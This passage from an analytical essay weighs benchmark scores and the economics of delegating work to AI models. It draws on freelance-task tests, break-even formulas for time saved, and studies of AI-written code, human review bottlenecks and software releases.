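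METR (2026) reached a compatible view of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. METR found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, mainly because it did well in a contest to train a small language model quickly. But METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR based part of this assessment on information from Anthropic, which could also suggest edits to the summary.

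### Matching freelancers and missing Epoch's standard

The tests differ in nearly every part of their design:

| Test | Source of tasks | What the model gets | Who or what grades | What counts as success | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects | A brief and all input files | Three people per project | Work as good as the freelancer's that a client would accept | 41.3% of projects |
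| InnovationEval | One machine-learning paper | A method to improve on and 3,000 hours of computing | Measured gains, checked by researchers | Matching the paper's improvement | 15% of it, for models that hadn't seen the paper |
| Kapoor's test | Two conference submissions | The research question, six days and $3,000 | The papers' authors | A high mark out of 6 | 2 out of 6 |
| Epoch's own test | Epoch's regular work | About as much context as a new hire | Rubrics based on Epoch's standard for staff | Meeting every requirement | No model met the standard in November |

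Part of the contrast between 41.3% and Epoch's verdict comes from the difference between succeeding on one task and succeeding on all of them. If Epoch used eleven tasks again in November and Fable 5.2 had an independent 41.3% chance of success on each, it would succeed on all eleven about once in 17,000 tries. If Hong meant that no model could do the whole set, the two results don't conflict.

If she meant that every attempt fell short, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. A model with a 41.3% chance of succeeding on each task would fail all eleven only about 0.3% of the time. Epoch's tasks would have to be harder for Fable 5.2 than the freelance projects, or Epoch's standard would have to be higher.

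Epoch's standard is probably higher than the freelancers'. They sold more than 6,000 hours of work for about $144,000, or less than $24 an hour. To succeed, a model has to match the work a freelancer delivered at that price, including any weaknesses the client accepted. Epoch publishes for readers who look for mistakes, and its staff usually revise their drafts using colleagues' comments before anyone outside sees them.

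Each freelance project also comes with everything needed to complete it, because the researchers removed projects that didn't. At Epoch, the model has to work out what matters from documents and examples, much as a new employee would. In the Center's runs, a critic sent weak work back for revision, which may be why some of it passed. A demanding reviewer might have caught the clutter in Fable 5.1's graphic for Epoch.

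The kind of work explains less than one might expect. Even in 2025, the few projects on which models matched freelancers included written reports and code for interactive charts, both of which Epoch's staff produce regularly. But the freelance client needed only one working chart, while a chart for Epoch also has to suit its article and match the rest of the site.

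## What work below the standard is worth to an employer

A chart that Epoch wouldn't publish may need ten minutes' work on its labels, or a designer may have to start again. Hong and colleagues grouped these outcomes together when they wrote that Epoch would have rejected or revised every October task. Their value to an employer is very different, because a chart with bad labels still saves a designer most of a morning, while a useless one wastes part of it.

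### What a 65% score leaves out

A rubric score can overstate how much of the paid work a model has done, because some requirements take much less time than others. Suppose a research report has ten requirements and would take a person eight hours. Six or seven of the requirements might be routine, such as working links, labeled graphs and the house format, and take an hour in all. The other seven hours go into working out what the data show and whether the conclusion holds. A model that meets only the routine requirements scores about 65% but has done an eighth of the work.

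Similarly, Manus, the best agent in the first round of the Remote Labor Index, succeeded on 2.5% of the freelance projects, but Scale AI reports that it earned only $1,720, about 1.2% of what the freelancers earned for all the projects. The projects it could do were worth less than average, though with only six successes that may be luck.

One unmet requirement can also be enough to get work rejected. If a task had ten requirements and a model's misses were independent, the model would need about a 93% chance of meeting each requirement to have an even chance of meeting all ten.

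In practice one misunderstanding can spoil several requirements at once, so the same average of 65% is compatible with very different chances of a pass:

| How a model could average 65% on ten requirements | Chance of meeting all ten |
| --- | --- |
| It always misses the same three or four | 0% |
| It has a 65% chance on each, independently | 1.3% |
| It understands the request 60% of the time and then has a 95% chance on each; otherwise it has a 20% chance on each | 36% |
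| It meets either all of them or none | 65% |

The October results look more like the top of this table than the bottom, since no model reliably met the standard. But people can plan around a model that always misses the same items. A designer who knows that the model gets the data and colors right but never the emphasis can add the emphasis by hand at the end.

### When handing over a task saves time

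Suppose a task takes a person 8 hours. Briefing the AI and checking its work take 1.5 hours, and if the person rejects the result, they redo the task from scratch. The AI's own running time doesn't count, because the person can do something else meanwhile. If the person accepts a share p of the results, the average time per task is:

hours = 1.5 + (1 − p) × 8

This is less than 8 hours when p is greater than 1.5 / 8, or about 19%. An employer can reject four results out of five and still save a little time. At an acceptance rate of 10%, the average task takes 8.7 hours, so delegating wastes time. At 41.3%, Fable 5.2's rate on the freelance projects, it takes 6.2 hours, and at 90% it takes 2.3.

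The p in this formula is the share of acceptable results, and using a rubric score instead gives badly wrong answers. With a rubric score of 65% as p, the formula predicts 4.3 hours, a saving of almost half. With the actual share of acceptable results in the independent case, 1.3%, the person spends 9.4 hours and would have been better off without AI.

Delegating a short task is less likely to save time, since explaining a two-hour job and checking the result can easily take an hour, which raises the break-even success rate to 50%. On OpenAI's GDPval, the break-even rate was about 27%, not far below GPT-5's 39% rate of wins and ties, so the model saved little time.

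An employer can also delegate only some tasks. If a model's work is acceptable 90% of the time on one of twelve equally long tasks and 5% of the time on the rest, the average is 12%, well below break-even. Handing over only that one task still cuts the time spent on it by 71%. Epoch did roughly this when it partly automated its basic charts.

The assumption that people redo rejected work from scratch matters a great deal. The next table changes only that assumption:

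| What happens to a rejected draft | Hours it takes | Break-even acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone repairs it | 6 | None: delegating pays even if every draft needs repair |
| Someone redoes the task with an hour's head start | 7 | 7% |
| Someone redoes the task from scratch | 8 | 19% |
| Someone spends two hours on repairs, gives up and redoes it | 10 | 35% |

A model that never meets the standard is still worth using if its average draft saves more than the 1.5 hours spent on briefing and checking. Hong's November verdict is compatible with this, but also with the bottom row, which is close to what happened to Anson Ho in February. He wrote about forty comments on Claude's article and then preferred to start over.

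Unnoticed errors raise the break-even. Suppose one in ten accepted results contains such an error, and each error later adds 40 hours of work, perhaps because Epoch has to correct a published finding and rerun the experiment. That averages 4 hours per accepted result, so accepting a result saves 4 hours instead of 8, and the break-even doubles to 37.5%. If one in five contains such an error, delegating never saves time. People also make errors that go unnoticed, so only the AI's additional ones should count.

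Checking more carefully helps, but if it raises the 1.5 hours to 3, the break-even is also 37.5%. AI research may be an especially bad case, because a reviewer would have had to go through the logs to catch the lucky reruns in Owen and Bye's test.

### A company that doubled its output of code

Software companies have had the most practice at using imperfect AI work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one company whose chief technology officer told the engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

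The researchers had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so people weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

Some of the doubling may have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month, and attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest reached everyone at once, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

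This happened with tools that had failed at Epoch. The company's main tool was Claude Code, which produced a website with wrong growth figures for Ho in February 2026, the same winter the company was closing in on its target. The company's developers could steer the agent, fix its mistakes and submit the change only when they were satisfied. The final merge rate of 85% is therefore an acceptance rate for people and AI together. It shows that their joint work can be far above break-even, even if the AI's unaided first attempts are not.

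Checking the work became the problem, because the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed must have grown about ninefold. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests.

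The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, which suggests that quality held up. Developers also weren't unusually likely to fix bugs in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues warn that these coarse measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. In terms of the break-even sum, the company saved time by checking less and accepted an unknown risk of hidden errors.

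It is hard to find out how many hours people spend correcting AI work. He and colleagues found that AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging and drew about 9% more comments, after adjusting for size. But a change can spend most of that time waiting in a queue, so the delay needn't mean 20% more labor. The changes also didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers had more to discuss without sending work back more often.

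Developers also complain about output that needs repair. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% named output that is "almost right but not quite" as their top frustration, according to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. That fits the rows of the repair table where repair takes longest, but the survey measured frustration rather than hours, and it covered older tools.

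Review is also declining elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with a trace of AI. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. For the paper's "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can explain at most part of why it is so low.

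### From code to releases

Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and measured output at six stages. A commit, in the third row, is a saved set of related changes.

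| Stage | Output after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 180% includes the work of autonomous agents and the 30% doesn't. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, explains that the researchers calculated no release effect for those agents because they can't release software themselves. Without the agents' work, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

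Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, meaning that extra code does little to make up for missing human effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by this factor:

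gain = [θ × A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

The −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the earlier stage produces 1% more. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Most of the gain comes from the first doubling because people limit output after that.

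The release figures may understate how much more teams are producing, because a team that ships once a month can put three times as much into each release without releasing more often. To see whether people were getting more out of the software, the researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. Either many of the new apps are poor or users haven't found them yet. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses.

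The commit figures may be somewhat high, too. Developers who adopted Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI, increased their commits by 23%. Docker may have made them more productive, but people also tend to pick up new tools when they are about to be busy.

### Why the economic effect lags

Hong and colleagues say their October results may explain why AI has had only a modest economic effect so far. If a person still has to find and fix every mistake in work that meets 65% of the requirements, companies can't hand that work over to AI. Epoch expects a much larger effect as models reach 100% on more and more tasks.

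A weaker version of Epoch's explanation fits the company that doubled its code. People had to stay involved because the AI's output wasn't reliable, and their time became the limit. The strict version, in which AI has little value until it meets the full standard, doesn't fit. Better output would need less checking, so Epoch's explanation overlaps with the limit on review. But some of the work between a pull request and a release has little to do with the quality of the code. Even if the code were flawless, somebody would still have to decide what the product should do, test it with customers and persuade people to use it.

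AI may also speed up only a small part of the job. *93% of developers use AI coding tools* cites monitoring data in which the median developer writes code for 52 minutes a day, about 11% of a 40-hour week. Even if AI made coding instant, it would free only that 11% unless it also helped with the rest of the job.

Slow reorganization is another explanation, and the company's experience supports it. The company had unlimited AI budgets, willing managers and many new projects, but still took ten months to approach its target. He and colleagues compare this with the computers of the 1970s to 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms changed how they worked. Demirer told Eastwood that companies should make teams smaller and move people to the later stages where work piles up. Few firms can do that in the weeks between frontier model releases.

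The two studies disagree about what makes the gains grow. In one, He and colleagues found that gains rose with a developer's accumulated use of AI, and that AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after new models came out. In the other, Demirer and colleagues found that the gains of early Claude Code users jumped when Claude Opus 4.5 arrived, and they credit the model more than practice. Reorganization and training explain more of the lag if practice matters most, while Epoch's explanation gains support if models do.

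Both results are uncertain. The comparison at the company includes only 36 developers who still worked without AI after the last model release, and it misses any improvement that reached everybody at once. Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 and the GitHub data end in December, so the jump is based on only a few weeks of data. Better models and more practice probably both contributed.

For software, the evidence favors the explanation that the human work after coding limits the gains. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains shrank from stage to stage, and He and colleagues found that reviewers fell behind. Slow reorganization helps explain why these limits last. Poor output is part of the reason people have to review so much, but it doesn't explain why nobody has found some good apps or why some decisions still wait for a person.

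Epoch's forecast that the effect will grow is more convincing than its explanation of the past, but the jump would come when the employer stops checking the work, not when a model reaches 100% on a task. In the break-even calculation, each additional percentage point of acceptance saves the same amount of time, about five minutes, and a perfect model would still leave 1.5 hours of briefing and checking per task. If checking takes an hour of that, dropping it lets the same person hand over three times as many tasks.

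An employer needs a long record of a model's results before it can safely stop checking the work. A model that fails one time in ten has about a 4% chance of producing 30 good results in a row. The company in He and colleagues' study began approving some changes automatically anyway, so businesses may stop checking before they know the work is good enough.

The effect on a whole job should also start small and grow faster as AI takes over more tasks. If a job consists of twelve equally long tasks and AI takes over one completely, the worker can do about 9% more. With six automated, output doubles, and with eleven it could rise twelvefold. This assumes that the worker can move freely to the remaining tasks, that somebody wants the extra output, and that no new bottleneck appears, although Ho argued in his essay for Epoch AI that one usually does.

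Both studies cover programming, where automatic tests catch many errors and a developer can easily reverse a bad change. A research institute can't take back a false finding as easily once people have read it, so the company's results may overstate what Epoch could gain from drafts of the same quality.
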